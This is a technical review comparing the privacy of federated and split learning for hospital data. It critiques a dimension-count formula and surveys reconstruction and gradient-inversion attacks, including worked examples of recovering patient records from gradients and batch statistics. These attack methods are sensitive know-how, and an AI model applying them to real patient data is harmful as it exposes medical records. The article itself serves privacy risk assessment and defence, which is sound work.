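The figures below are new calculations, because Li and colleagues did not apply their formula to their five-client experiments. The calculations use the paper's parameter totals and dataset sizes, with each training set divided equally among five hospitals. The last column assumes that the hospitals use secure aggregation.

| Dataset | Records per hospital | Federated, dimensions per record | Split, dimensions per record | Federated with secure aggregation |
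|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 17,999 | 13 | 2,304 | 2.6 |
| OrganAMNIST | 6,916 | 34 | 2,304 | 6.8 |
| BloodMNIST | 2,392 | 98 | 2,304 | 20 |
| eICU | 6,000 | 260 | 128 | 52 |
| Vanderbilt | 5,257 | 35 | 64 | 7.1 |

Plain federated learning reveals fewer dimensions than split learning on four of the five datasets, by the study's own measure. The difference is a factor of 176 on PathMNIST but less than two on Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt figure assumes that all 26,283 records were used for training, because the size of the test set is not reported. Federated learning would still reveal fewer dimensions there as long as more than 55% of the records were used for training.

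eICU clearly favours split learning, with 128 dimensions per record against about 260. Its network has more than six times as many parameters as any of the others, and 6,000 records per hospital are too few to bring the average down.

Dividing the same data among more hospitals raises the number of dimensions federated learning reveals per patient, because each hospital has fewer records. Split learning would reveal less than federated learning on the Vanderbilt data with ten hospitals, on BloodMNIST with 118 and on PathMNIST with nearly 900. On eICU it does so with three. The number of hospitals can therefore change which method reveals less according to the formula, even when the model and the total amount of data stay the same.

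Secure aggregation changes the comparison more than any of this. If the server can see only the sum of the updates, the relevant number of records is the consortium's total, and federated learning reveals fewer dimensions per record than split learning on all five datasets. This weakens the advice to small clinics. With the eICU network, a clinic with 500 records would reveal 3,117 dimensions per record in plain federated learning. In a consortium with 30,000 records in total that used secure aggregation, the figure would be 52, compared with 128 for split learning.

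In a separate, qualitative table, Li and colleagues rate federated learning with secure computation as low in computational efficiency. That may be a good reason for a small clinic to avoid it, but it is not a privacy concern. Collusion among the other participants would also remain a risk.

### The second server in SplitFed

The advantage of split learning on eICU depends on leaving one of the two servers out of the count. Li and colleagues used SplitFed, in which the hospitals also send the weights of their own layers to a second server, the fed server, for averaging. *FedLite* (2022) gives each client's upload per step as the number of weights in the client's layers plus $d$ values for every record in the batch. The eICU study counts only the $d$ values per record.

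The omission hardly matters for the images, where the client has fewer than 3,000 weights, but it matters a great deal for eICU. If each of the five hospitals sends its 1,556,475 weights once a round, that adds 259 values per record to the 128 in the smashed data, for a total of 387, compared with 260 for federated learning.

The threshold changes too. Let $N_c$ be the number of parameters in the client's layers and $N_s$ the number in the server's layers, so that $N = N_c + N_s$. Counting everything that leaves the hospital, SplitFed sends fewer values per record than federated learning when

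$$d + \frac{N_c}{n} < \frac{N_c + N_s}{n}, \quad \text{or} \quad n < \frac{N_s}{d}$$

For eICU, the server's layers have 2,081 parameters, so SplitFed does better only for a hospital with 16 records or fewer. The threshold falls from 2,907 to 98 for Vanderbilt and from 102 to about 101 for the image data.

Li and colleagues assume a trustworthy fed server, so they could argue that what it receives does not count as a disclosure. But a consortium with such a third party could also have it average ordinary federated updates. The main server would then see only the average, and the last column of the table above would give the federated figures.

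### The ResNet-50 example

The image networks in the study are tiny by current standards, and larger networks have higher thresholds. Li and colleagues use ResNet-50, a widely used image network with over 23 million parameters, as an example. They cut it after the pooling layer near the end, where they give the width as 512. Each hospital would then need over 44,000 records to justify federated learning.

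The width is wrong, because the pooled layer of ResNet-50 has 512 × 4 = 2,048 outputs, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, part of a standard neural-network library. Only the smaller versions, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, have 512. The full ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 parameters, of which 2,049,000 belong to a last layer that sorts images into 1,000 everyday categories. A medical model would replace that layer with a much smaller one, leaving about 23.5 million parameters. Dividing that by 2,048 gives a threshold of about 11,500 records, roughly a quarter of the published figure.

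The correction makes no difference to a small clinic, which has far fewer records than either threshold, 11,500 or 44,000. But a hospital with 18,000 images, as in the PathMNIST experiment, should choose split learning under the published threshold and federated learning under the corrected one.

The cut after the pooling layer in this example is also a problem for small clinics, because a clinic would have to train every layer except the last, about 23.5 million parameters, on its own machines. A shallower cut would remove most of that work, but the smashed data would usually be much larger and the threshold lower.

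### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a single round, but training in the study took 50 passes over the data. Over those passes, a Vanderbilt hospital would send 50 × 64 = 3,200 numbers about each record, more than the 2,808 numbers in the record. An attacker who knew the client's weights at every pass would have more equations than unknowns after 44 passes. However, the later equations would largely repeat the earlier ones, because the weights change only slightly from one pass to the next.

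A hospital in federated learning also sends updates repeatedly, but it can make several passes over its data before each one. With five passes per round, 50 passes take ten rounds, so a hospital training on PathMNIST would reveal about 131 dimensions per record over the whole of training, compared with 115,200 in split learning.

The count also omits the label that basic split learning sends with each record. Including it would raise the Vanderbilt figure only from 64 to 65, even if the label were an HIV diagnosis.

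In a U-shaped design, the hospital sends gradients instead of labels. If a Vanderbilt hospital kept the first and last layers of the network, the server would return 32 numbers for each record, and the hospital would send back 32 gradient values. This would raise the count to 96 per record and lower the threshold to 1,938.

The count also excludes the gradients that the server returns for the smashed data. An honest-but-curious server learns nothing new from these gradients because it calculated them itself, but a malicious server could choose them to make later smashed data reveal more.

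The count, 64 dimensions for a Vanderbilt record, stays the same whether or not the server knows the client's weights. Yet Li and colleagues recognise that this knowledge matters. They warn that if the server colludes with one client, protection for the other clients' data "would be greatly diminished".

### Communication cost and a first comparison

The formula is a much better measure of network traffic. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues had already derived the same threshold for traffic in *Detailed comparison of communication efficiency of split learning and federated learning* (2019). They counted the values that each client exchanges with the server in one pass over the data. In federated learning, the client uploads and downloads all $N$ model parameters, or $2N$ values. In split learning, it sends $d$ values for each of its $n$ records and receives a gradient of the same size for each,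 or $2nd$ values. The two totals are equal when $n = N/d$.

For PathMNIST, a hospital would exchange about 83 million values per pass in split learning and 470,000 in federated learning. At four bytes per value, 50 passes would total 16.6 gigabytes in split learning and 94 megabytes in federated learning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that split learning needs more communication and attribute this to the exchange after every batch. *Communication-Efficient Split Learning via Adaptive Feature-Wise Compression* (2023) describes this traffic as a major bottleneck that grows with batch size and the width of the smashed data.

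Singh and colleagues also worked out the case where each client passes its weights on to the next. If $\eta$ is the client's share of the parameters, the threshold becomes

$$n = \frac{(2 - \eta)\,N}{2d}$$

The threshold is close to $N/d$ when the client holds almost none of the model, and close to half that when it holds nearly all of it. For eICU, it falls from 12,176 records to about 6,100 as the client's share grows. At the lower threshold, a hospital with 6,000 records would exchange almost the same amount of data with either method. In the scenarios that Singh and colleagues modelled on hospitals, with large models and few clients, the two methods usually exchanged roughly equal amounts, and federated learning exchanged less when the hospitals had more data.

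A consortium can also use the count early in a design, after choosing a network but before testing what an attacker could recover. The count shows that a small hospital's records benefit less from averaging in plain federated learning, and it makes a poorly placed cut easy to spot. In the image network, moving the cut to the first layer after the convolutions (the layers that scan the image with small filters) would reduce the smashed data from 2,304 values to 128. The hospital would then hold 92% of the parameters instead of about 1%, and with five hospitals, plain federated learning would still reveal fewer dimensions than split learning on all three image datasets.

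## Why a dimension count does not measure privacy

A dimension count weights every number equally, regardless of what information it contains or who can read it. Li and colleagues presented this as a simplification. The count fails as a measure of privacy in several separate ways, and correcting one does not correct the others.

### How much one number can hold

Computers usually store each value in the smashed data as 32 binary digits, or bits, so the 64 values that a Vanderbilt hospital sends for each record can hold up to 2,048 bits. Identifying a person takes far fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of people a code can tell apart, so 33 bits can distinguish about 8.6 billion people, more than the population of the Earth. Fifteen bits are enough to give each of the 26,283 Vanderbilt records its own code, so even a single 32-bit value has room for a code that identifies a record.

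The clinical content of a record can also be small. Suppose a record has 2,808 yes-or-no entries, of which 20 are "yes". There are about $2^{168}$ ways to choose those 20 entries, so 168 bits can encode the whole record, and six 32-bit values can hold them.

These figures are upper limits, and an ordinary trained layer packs information far less tightly. But they mean that a low count alone rules out very little. The count also depends on how the hospital encodes its values. If it joined the 64 values end to end into one 2,048-bit number, the count would fall from 64 to 1, but the server would learn exactly as much. Rounding each value to 8 bits would reduce the capacity by three-quarters without changing the count.

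### One sensitive value and a thousand harmless ones

Bits do not measure harm either, although counting them instead of values would solve the encoding problem. In a group where one person in 100 has HIV, a test result carries 0.08 bits of information on average, because nearly all results are negative. The day of the month on which someone was born carries almost five bits, but most patients would much rather reveal that than their HIV test result.

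The count can also be far too high. The Vanderbilt network's threshold turns every negative sum into zero, so an output whose sum is negative for every patient is always zero. A layer with 1,000 such outputs would add 1,000 dimensions per record without giving the server any information about patients. A hospital could greatly lower its count by removing these outputs, but this wouldn't protect any patient. It could also lower its count by dropping ten routine blood values while keeping the HIV result, which would still expose the most sensitive item.

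### Medical images vary in few directions

A greyscale knee X-ray at 224 by 224 pixels consists of 50,176 numbers. Most of them can be predicted from the rest, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and all knees have roughly the same layout. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) defines the intrinsic dimension of a dataset as the smallest number of independent quantities that can describe it without substantial loss. For example, a point on a bent wire has three coordinates, but one number, its distance along the wire, is enough to locate it.

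Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, estimated this dimension from the distances between images. On a wire, doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times as many. The estimator reverses this reasoning. It considers the 20 nearest neighbours of an image. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$th of them, the estimate $m$ for that image is given by

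$$\frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{19} \sum_{j=1}^{19} \ln \frac{r_{20}}{r_j}$$

When the dimension is high, a slightly larger distance includes many more neighbours, so the 20 distances are almost equal. The logarithms are then close to zero, so $1/m$ is small and $m$ is large.

Using 7,500 images from each radiology collection, Konz and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 13 for knee X-rays, 14 for X-rays of bones and joints, and 20 for chest X-rays. The estimate for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, is 43. Resizing the medical images made little difference, so the number of pixels is almost useless for judging how much the images vary.

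The width of a cut layer does not measure privacy either. Konz and Mazurowski found that the intrinsic dimension of a dataset is an approximate upper limit on that of the representations a network learns from it. For chest X-rays, the outputs of a cut layer with 2,304 outputs would then vary in only about 20 independent directions, and a layer with 128 outputs could represent all of them. Using the narrower layer would reduce the number of outputs by a factor of 18 but might not remove any information.

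Intrinsic dimension would not make a good privacy measure. It describes a whole dataset and allows for a minor loss of information, which could include one patient's small tumour. The seven medical collections contained only radiology images, so the estimates may not carry over to images of colon tissue or blood cells.

### Recovering a record from a few measurements

Compressed sensing is the study of how to solve problems with fewer equations than unknowns by using what is already known about the answer. The Vanderbilt layer is one such problem, with 64 equations for 2,808 unknowns.

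Suppose the attacker knows that exactly one of a record's 2,808 entries is not zero. The hospital sends two numbers: the sum of all the entries, and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position in the list. If the numbers are 5 and 8,500, the non-zero entry must be 5 and its position must be 8,500 / 5 = 1,700, so the attacker can recover all 2,808 entries from two numbers.

Practical methods can handle several non-zero entries and some noise. Lasso, a common one, searches for a record that fits the measurements and has few non-zero entries. Medical images are known to suit compressed sensing, which researchers have long studied as a way to produce CT and MRI scans from fewer measurements.

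Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, replaced the assumption that most entries are zero with a more flexible one. A generative model is a network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. Given measurements $y = Ax + \eta$ of an unknown image $x$, where $A$ holds the weights and $\eta$ is noise, their method searches for the list $z$ whose image would have produced nearly the same measurements. It does this by gradient descent on

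$$\lVert A\,G(z) - y \rVert^2$$

They also proved that this can work. Let $G$ have $k$ inputs, $L$ layers and simple thresholds like those in the Vanderbilt network, and let the images have $p$ values. If the entries of $A$ are random draws from a normal distribution, a number of measurements proportional to $k L \log p$ is enough. With high probability, the image $G(\hat{z})$ that the search finds then satisfies

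$$\lVert G(\hat{z}) - x \rVert \le 6 \min_{z} \lVert G(z) - x \rVert + 3 \lVert \eta \rVert + 2\epsilon$$

The first term on the right depends on how closely the generative model can match the true image. The second depends on the noise, and the third on how far the search stopped from the best fit (this $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with differential privacy). The attacker gets a close likeness of the patient's scan if the model can produce one, there is little noise and the search succeeds. The number of measurements needed depends mainly on the complexity of the generative model and rises only with the logarithm of the image size.

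Bora and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the same number as the greyscale CT images in Li and colleagues' study. With 25 measurements, about 3% of the number of pixels, it was as accurate as Lasso was with 400. For photographs of faces with 12,288 values, 500 measurements, or about 4%, gave reasonable reconstructions. The Vanderbilt client sends just over 2% of the original number of values.

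The theorem does not apply directly to split learning. It assumes that the attacker knows $A$ and that the weights are random, but a server acting alone does not know $A$, and a client's weights come from training. The threshold after the client's layer also hides the size of every negative sum. A generative model can only produce images like those it learned from, which is why accuracy on the digits stopped improving after about 100 measurements. A reconstructed scan could therefore look convincing and still lack an abnormality that was absent from the model's training data.

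### What an exact average reveals

Using the count to measure privacy assumes that averaging divides the risk equally among patients. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact share of its 10,000 patients who have HIV, and the figure is 0.0037. By the count, the hospital has revealed one ten-thousandth of a dimension about each patient. But someone who knows the HIV status of all but one patient can multiply 0.0037 by 10,000 to get 37 cases. If 36 of the patients they know about have HIV, the remaining patient must have it too.

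Few attackers know 9,999 test results, but they may not need to. If the hospital also published the proportion of positive results yesterday, when it had 9,999 patients, an attacker can multiply each day's proportion by that day's number of patients to get 36 cases yesterday and 37 today. An attacker who knows which patient joined the hospital's list in between then learns that this patient tested positive.

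Rounding to three decimal places would usually hide the change, since one patient moves the average by only 0.0001. But if the number of cases rose from 34 to 35, the rounded figure would change from 0.003 to 0.004. Reliable protection requires random noise, which is the basis of differential privacy.

Some averages in a model update can also depend on fewer patients than others. Suppose a hospital training the Vanderbilt network has only one patient with a non-zero value for a rare diagnosis. If the hospital computes one gradient over all its records, the gradient for the 64 weights attached to that diagnosis comes from that patient alone. A server that knows the number of records can undo the averaging by multiplying by that number. For a hospital with 5,257 records, the dimension count would still be 35 per patient, including this one.

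The reasoning behind a dimension count is much more sensible when an attacker knows nothing about the other patients and sees only one average. In that case, an average over 10,000 people reveals very little about any one of them.

### What the attacker already knows

The formula does not account for the attacker, so the count is the same whether the attacker is a stranger or a former employer who knows half of the patient's history. Staab and colleagues warn that side information is especially dangerous when strongly correlated with the sensitive values. An attacker who knows a patient's medications, for example, may need only a little information from the smashed data to infer a diagnosis.

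Minimisation can still protect an attribute when an attacker has side information. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) tested methods that replace exact values with broader ranges, using records derived from the US census. Even when the attacker had every other attribute in full detail, giving the last one only as a range made it noticeably harder to reconstruct. The protection came from coarsening that attribute, while the number of values in each record stayed the same.

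The client could replace its trained weights with random ones, so that the server receives only a few randomly weighted sums of each record. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a random projection roughly preserves the distances between records even when it greatly reduces the number of values. The projection can therefore still be useful, but patients with similar records will also have similar projections.

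In *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2012), Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues note that other researchers broke an earlier method that relied on projection alone. Their own method adds random noise to every projected value before publication, and they prove that it satisfies differential privacy even against someone who knows all but one attribute of one person. They exclude cases where similarity to a particular person is itself sensitive.

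The amount of noise required in the proof depends on how far a change in one attribute can move the whole list of projected values. The standard projections are scaled so that this distance is about 1, however long the list is. The number of dimensions therefore has little effect on the noise needed for provable privacy in this setting. A hospital that published 64 values per patient would need about as much noise on each value as one that published 2,304.

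The title of Blocki, Blum and colleagues' *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (2012) appears to contradict this because it omits two conditions. The database must have large singular values, which means roughly that it varies a good deal in every direction. Otherwise one person's data can stand out. The random weights must also remain secret, because they are the only source of uncertainty.

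The counterexample is a network of links, which could be a hospital's record of contacts between patients. The hospital assigns each contact a random number, adds it to one patient's total and subtracts it from the other's, then publishes the totals. If someone adds up the totals for one ward, the numbers for contacts within the ward cancel, much as the masks do in secure aggregation. If the ward's patients had no contacts outside it, the sum is exactly zero for any choice of random numbers. One contact with another ward makes the sum non-zero with certainty, so the published totals reveal whether any such contact took place.

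Blocki and colleagues solve this by making a small, publicly known change to the database before projecting it. In the simplest case, they replace every zero with a small positive number so that one extra entry no longer stands out. An ordinary cut layer has no such adjustment and no added noise. Its weights are not random, and it processes the same records again on every pass. Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) put a random projection at the cut layer in *LightSplit*. They say that reducing dimensions does not guarantee privacy, and they test their design with attacks instead.

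### Why a useful representation reveals more than the task

The content of the smashed data may matter more than their size, and a hospital could perhaps train its layers to pass on only what the task needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is possible.

Let $X$ be a patient's record, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the representation that the hospital sends. The label itself can reveal other facts. If the task is to predict who needs a certain HIV drug, the answer gives away the diagnosis. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task, and they do not hold it against the representation. Their definition asks only that $Z$ add little to what $Y$ already reveals. A representation meets it with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every attribute $S$ and the best possible attacker,

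$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Y]} \le 2^{\gamma}$$

The usefulness of $Z$ is measured in the same way, as the improvement in guessing the label:

$$I_\infty(Y;Z) = \log_2 \frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ from } Z]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ without } Z]}$$

By the theorem, usefulness cannot exceed $\gamma$. This bound also holds if we measure usefulness by ordinary mutual information. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible records and labels, and that every label has some chance of occurring with every record.

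Suppose half of all patients go home the next day, so that a blind guess is right 50% of the time, and that a guess based on the representation is right 80% of the time, or 1.6 times as often. An attacker must then be able to guess some other attribute at least 1.6 times as successfully with the representation as with the outcome alone.

A representation with few dimensions can still reveal information about a patient's health. If two patients both went home, the model might have given one a 90% chance of doing so and the other 55%. A representation that supports good predictions has to reflect this difference, which carries information about their health that the shared outcome does not. This would be true even if the hospital sent only the predicted probability, which has a dimension count of 1.

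The theorem's condition on labels plausibly holds for discharge and readmission, which are uncertain even to someone who has read the whole record. But the organ shown in a CT slice is much closer to a fixed function of the image. For such a task the hospital could, in principle, send only the organ's name and reveal nothing more, although a hospital that could identify the organ itself would have little need for the model.

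The theorem does not identify which attribute leaks, so it might be an obscure combination of facts that no one would want to know. Stadler and colleagues therefore tested ordinary attributes, such as "smiling" and "oval face", using 13,143 labelled photographs of faces. They trained a network to predict one attribute at a time and gave the attacker the output of its last hidden layer. For every task, the attacker gained more on at least one other attribute than the model gained on its own task. For instance, a model trained to detect smiling helped the attacker infer whether the person was white.

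Retraining each network to hide its most exposed attribute worked for that attribute, but each time another attribute leaked more than the theorem's limit would allow for a safe representation. The same trade-off appeared in other layers, in two sets of tabular data and in the gradients that clients share in federated learning. A hospital can still use this kind of training to protect one diagnosis it is particularly worried about, but it cannot expect the smashed data to reveal only information about the task.

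### Testing whether smaller datasets resist attack

*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the link between the quantity of data and privacy risk. The researchers deleted as many entries as they could from each dataset while ensuring that a model trained on the rest stayed accurate, and then attacked the remaining data. Two of the datasets were the financial details of 11,162 bank customers and 1,797 images of handwritten digits.

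Much of the data was unnecessary for the task. With the best method, training on 18.75% of the bank data lowered the model's accuracy by only 2%, and training on 6.25% lowered it by 5%.

In the re-identification attack, the attacker had everyone's complete original record and tried to match each one to its record in the reduced dataset. The score for each person was 1 if the correct record was the attacker's first guess, 1/2 if it was the second, 1/3 if it was the third, and so on. With only about 20% of the digit data left, the average score was still close to 1 for most of the methods, which means the attacker's first guess was usually correct.

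The method of removing data mattered more than the amount removed. Feature selection, which keeps the same few attributes for everyone, did little to prevent re-identification in either dataset, because the remaining attributes could still single people out. Deleting whole records at random reduced the risk roughly in line with the size of the dataset, because a person who is no longer in the dataset can't be re-identified from it. A narrow cut layer is more like feature selection than record deletion, because it keeps a few values for every patient.

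The second attack tried to fill in the deleted entries using general statistics about similar data. It had some success even at the smallest dataset sizes. The digits were easier to protect than the bank data against this attack but harder to protect against re-identification, so no single figure could rank the two datasets by risk.

Datasets of equal size can also contain quite different information. Ganesh and colleagues ran one method five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, and no two results shared more than 26% of their entries. When they biased the methods towards deleting attributes with many distinct values, which are the most identifying, the re-identification risk for the digits fell by more than half at the same accuracy.

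The attacker in the re-identification test was unusually well informed, and neither dataset was medical. The study also deleted entries, whereas a cut layer mixes them together. It is still a fair test of the assumption behind a dimension count, that risk falls in proportion to the number of values, and this assumption was badly wrong for the digits dataset.

### What a sound measure has to specify

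Staab and colleagues list the number of features an attacker can access as a privacy metric, but call it a "naïve measure" because it ignores correlations between features. Their other metrics all measure how well some attack succeeds.

| Metric | What the attacker attempts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Predict the original values from the reduced data | A better attacker might succeed where the test failed |
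| Linkability, or re-identification | Match a record to another dataset | The result depends on which other datasets the tester has |
| Singling out | Isolate one individual in the data | The result depends heavily on the size and variety of the dataset |
| Membership inference | Tell whether a record was in the training data | It reveals little about how much detail each record gives away |
| Model inversion | Recover typical training inputs from the finished model | A typical input may not match any real patient |
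| Data extraction | Recover whole training records from the finished model | Tests for exact copies miss close ones |

A consortium has to choose among these based on which attacker it is worried about. Staab and colleagues distinguish six attackers by the point at which they gain access, from someone who intercepts data during collection to someone who obtains only the finished model. In split learning, the consortium also has to specify whether the server has the client's weights, has similar records to learn from, and follows the protocol. A test against a server with none of these advantages provides little evidence about the risk from a server that colludes with a hospital.

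The harm needs to be defined just as specifically, because an attacker's success rate is only meaningful when compared with a baseline. An attacker who guesses a patient's exact age correctly 20% of the time has learned a great deal, even though someone who always guesses "negative" for HIV would be right 99% of the time and learn nothing if one patient in 100 had the virus. Staab and colleagues recommend reporting results for each attribute separately, as well as any overall score.

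The unit of protection matters too. It could be one attribute, as in Kenthapadi and colleagues' proof, one record, or everything a hospital holds about one patient, such as all 300 or so slices of a CT scan. Averages over patients can also mislead. An attack that perfectly recovers the records of ten people with a rare disease but fails on the other 9,990 patients has an average success rate of 0.1%.

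A privacy measure has to cover everything the attacker will receive over time. Suppose a hospital gives a patient's age as 30 to 39 in one release and as 35 to 44 in another. Each range spans ten years, but together they show that the patient is between 35 and 39. Kenthapadi and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing each person's projection once and running every later analysis on the published version. Split learning cannot do this while the client's layers are still training, because their outputs change. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the server received 50 versions of the smashed data for every record, so a test that attacked only one version would use a fiftieth of what the server had.

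## What can be recovered from federated updates

A server can recover a patient record exactly from some federated updates. With others, it has to search for a record that would have produced the same update, and the search may fail. Researchers call both attacks gradient inversion. In recent tests, gradient inversion mostly failed on images when the network was large and modern, although early demonstrations had made it look like a general threat to federated learning. The recent tests did not cover tabular records or a server that breaks the protocol.

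### Dividing one gradient by another

The exact method works on a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every input feeds every output, and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. With three inputs, one output computes

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 + b$$

Let $\delta$ be the rate at which the loss rises as $s$ rises. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is $\delta$ times the input it multiplies, while the gradient for the bias is $\delta$ alone:

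$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \delta \, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \delta$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x_j$.

For example, suppose a patient is 70 years old, has diabetes (coded as 1) and has been in hospital three times, and $\delta$ is 0.02. The hospital sends gradients of 1.4, 0.02 and 0.06 for the weights and 0.02 for the bias. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets 70, 1 and 3. It doesn't need the weights or the label to do this, however many layers there are above the first.

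Division does not recover an individual record when the gradients are summed over a batch of patients. If the batch also includes a second patient, aged 40, without diabetes and with one admission, whose $\delta$ is 0.03, the gradients add up to 2.6, 0.02 and 0.09 for the weights and 0.05 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient then gives the server 52, 0.4 and 1.8, which is a weighted average of the two records.

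The threshold in the Vanderbilt network can undo the mixing. When it sets an output to zero for a patient, $\delta$ is also zero, so that patient contributes nothing to the gradients for that output. If an output is positive for only one patient in the batch, its gradients therefore reveal that patient's record exactly. As a rough guide, if each of the 64 outputs is positive for a random half of patients, the expected number of outputs that isolate one patient is 32 in a batch of two, about 0.6 in a batch of ten, and about 0.001 in a batch of 20.

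Extra local steps don't protect a patient whose record an output has isolated. With plain gradient descent, each step adds another multiple of the same record to the weights and the same multiple to the bias, so the ratio of the two total updates stays the same. When records consist of yes-or-no diagnosis codes, the server can often tell that it has recovered a single record, because a single record contains only zeros and ones, while a mixture usually contains fractions. This check isn't available for other kinds of data, and *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack designed to make its reconstructions verifiable.

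Recovering every record at a large hospital is much harder than recovering one. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has only a model's trained weights. Each parameter supplies one equation, and each record adds one unknown for every value in it and one for its influence on the weights. With fewer equations than unknowns, recovery is impossible in general. The Vanderbilt network has 186,049 parameters and would have 2,809 unknowns per record, so it has enough equations for at most 66 records. This limits how many records an attacker can recover at once, but not the risk to any one patient. The limit is looser when records are mostly zeros, as in compressed sensing.

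### Searching for an image that fits

Image networks usually start with convolutional layers, which reuse small filters across the picture, so the division doesn't work directly. The attacker can instead match gradients. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to work by Zhu, Liu and Han in 2019.

The server starts with random noise in place of the image, runs it through the shared model and computes the gradient it would produce. It compares this with the gradient the hospital sent, changes the pixels slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats the process about 10,000 times. If $g^*$ is the hospital's gradient and $g(x)$ the gradient for a candidate image $x$, a common version minimises

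$$1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g^* \rVert} + \lambda R(x)$$

The first two terms cancel when the gradients point in the same direction. The last term, $R(x)$, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because these are less common in real images than in noise.

Larger batches make the search for the original images harder because many different sets of images can produce nearly the same gradient. Local training steps also make it harder because the server has to simulate them without knowing which images the hospital used in each.

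The remaining obstacle is batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales values using their mean and variance in the current batch. The server needs both to reproduce the hospital's gradient. Hospitals often send running averages of them along with the weights, typically calculated as 90% of the old value plus 10% of the new batch's value. Valadi and colleagues point out that the server can recover the batch's values from these averages after a single local step. If it sent out a mean of 2.0 and got back 2.3, the batch mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0.

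Early attacks assumed that the attacker knew the batch statistics and the labels. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that some of the best attacks of the time became much weaker without this information. The paper still judged batches of fewer than 32 images unsafe.

### Chest X-rays from nine clients

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested the attack on medical images under ordinary training conditions. Nine simulated clients trained ResNet-18 to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images each and used batches of four or eight, while the ninth had a single X-ray. In each of 100 rounds, every client made one pass over its images and updated its batch statistics during the pass.

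The attacker had the current model and each client's update and running statistics, and began the search from an average of X-rays in another public collection. Even so, the attack succeeded only against the client with one image. For the other clients, including those with eight images, the reconstructions were generally less like the originals than the starting average was. Late in training, some reconstructions looked like real chest X-rays but matched none in the training set. The same pattern appeared when clients trained on colour photographs of the retina.

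Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk of recovering data from federated updates. They worked at NVIDIA, which makes federated learning software, but they tested unusually small batches and datasets, which favour the attacker. They did not test potentially stronger attacks that use generative models.

They also found that the attack failed when the server did not receive the batch statistics. Withholding these may be a weaker defence than it appeared. On a different version of ResNet-18, trained on small everyday photographs, Valadi and colleagues estimated the statistics from other images. They scored the reconstructions for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. The reconstructions scored 0.040 with the estimates, 0.054 with the exact batch statistics and 0.030 with the older method, which used the hospital's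 running averages. All three scores are low, so the researchers also judged the images by eye.

Some later papers cite the X-ray study for the opposite of what it concluded. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as showing that medical images such as greyscale X-rays are "highly vulnerable to reconstruction". The paper also proposes a more useful idea, in which each hospital tries to reconstruct its own images before sending an update, scores each image by how closely the reconstruction resembles it, and adds more noise for those at greatest risk. Rare or unusual images may be easier to recover because they change the model more.

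### The 2025 and 2026 assessments

Valadi and colleagues gave an honest-but-curious server the easiest conditions they could without giving it a learned model of the data. Each update came from one image and one training step, and the server knew the label. They tried to reconstruct images of the standard size, 224 by 224 pixels, from the updates of five modern image networks. Only Swin-T's updates produced anything recognisable, and only coarse shapes and colours. Adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. The attack also failed on three networks that locate objects in photographs when they were trained in the normal way.

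An attack may fail only because its search was poor. Researchers tested for this by moving in a straight line from random noise to the true image and, at many points, comparing the next step with ten random steps of the same length. For the three object-detection networks, a random step improved the match more than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of comparisons. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have had almost no guidance towards the true image.

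Small details of a network's design greatly affected what the attack could recover. It recovered recognisable images from a version of ResNet-18 that applied normalisation before each convolution, but nothing meaningful from a version with the same depth and width that applied it afterwards. A hospital therefore can't judge its risk from the name of the network it uses.

The study used a single target image in each setting, and several of its authors work for Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated learning software. The authors excluded attackers with a model of what the images usually look like, and they acknowledge that an earlier attack of that kind reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers. They also warn that common medical imaging designs, which use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Li and colleagues'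 networks for 28-by-28 images fit that description.

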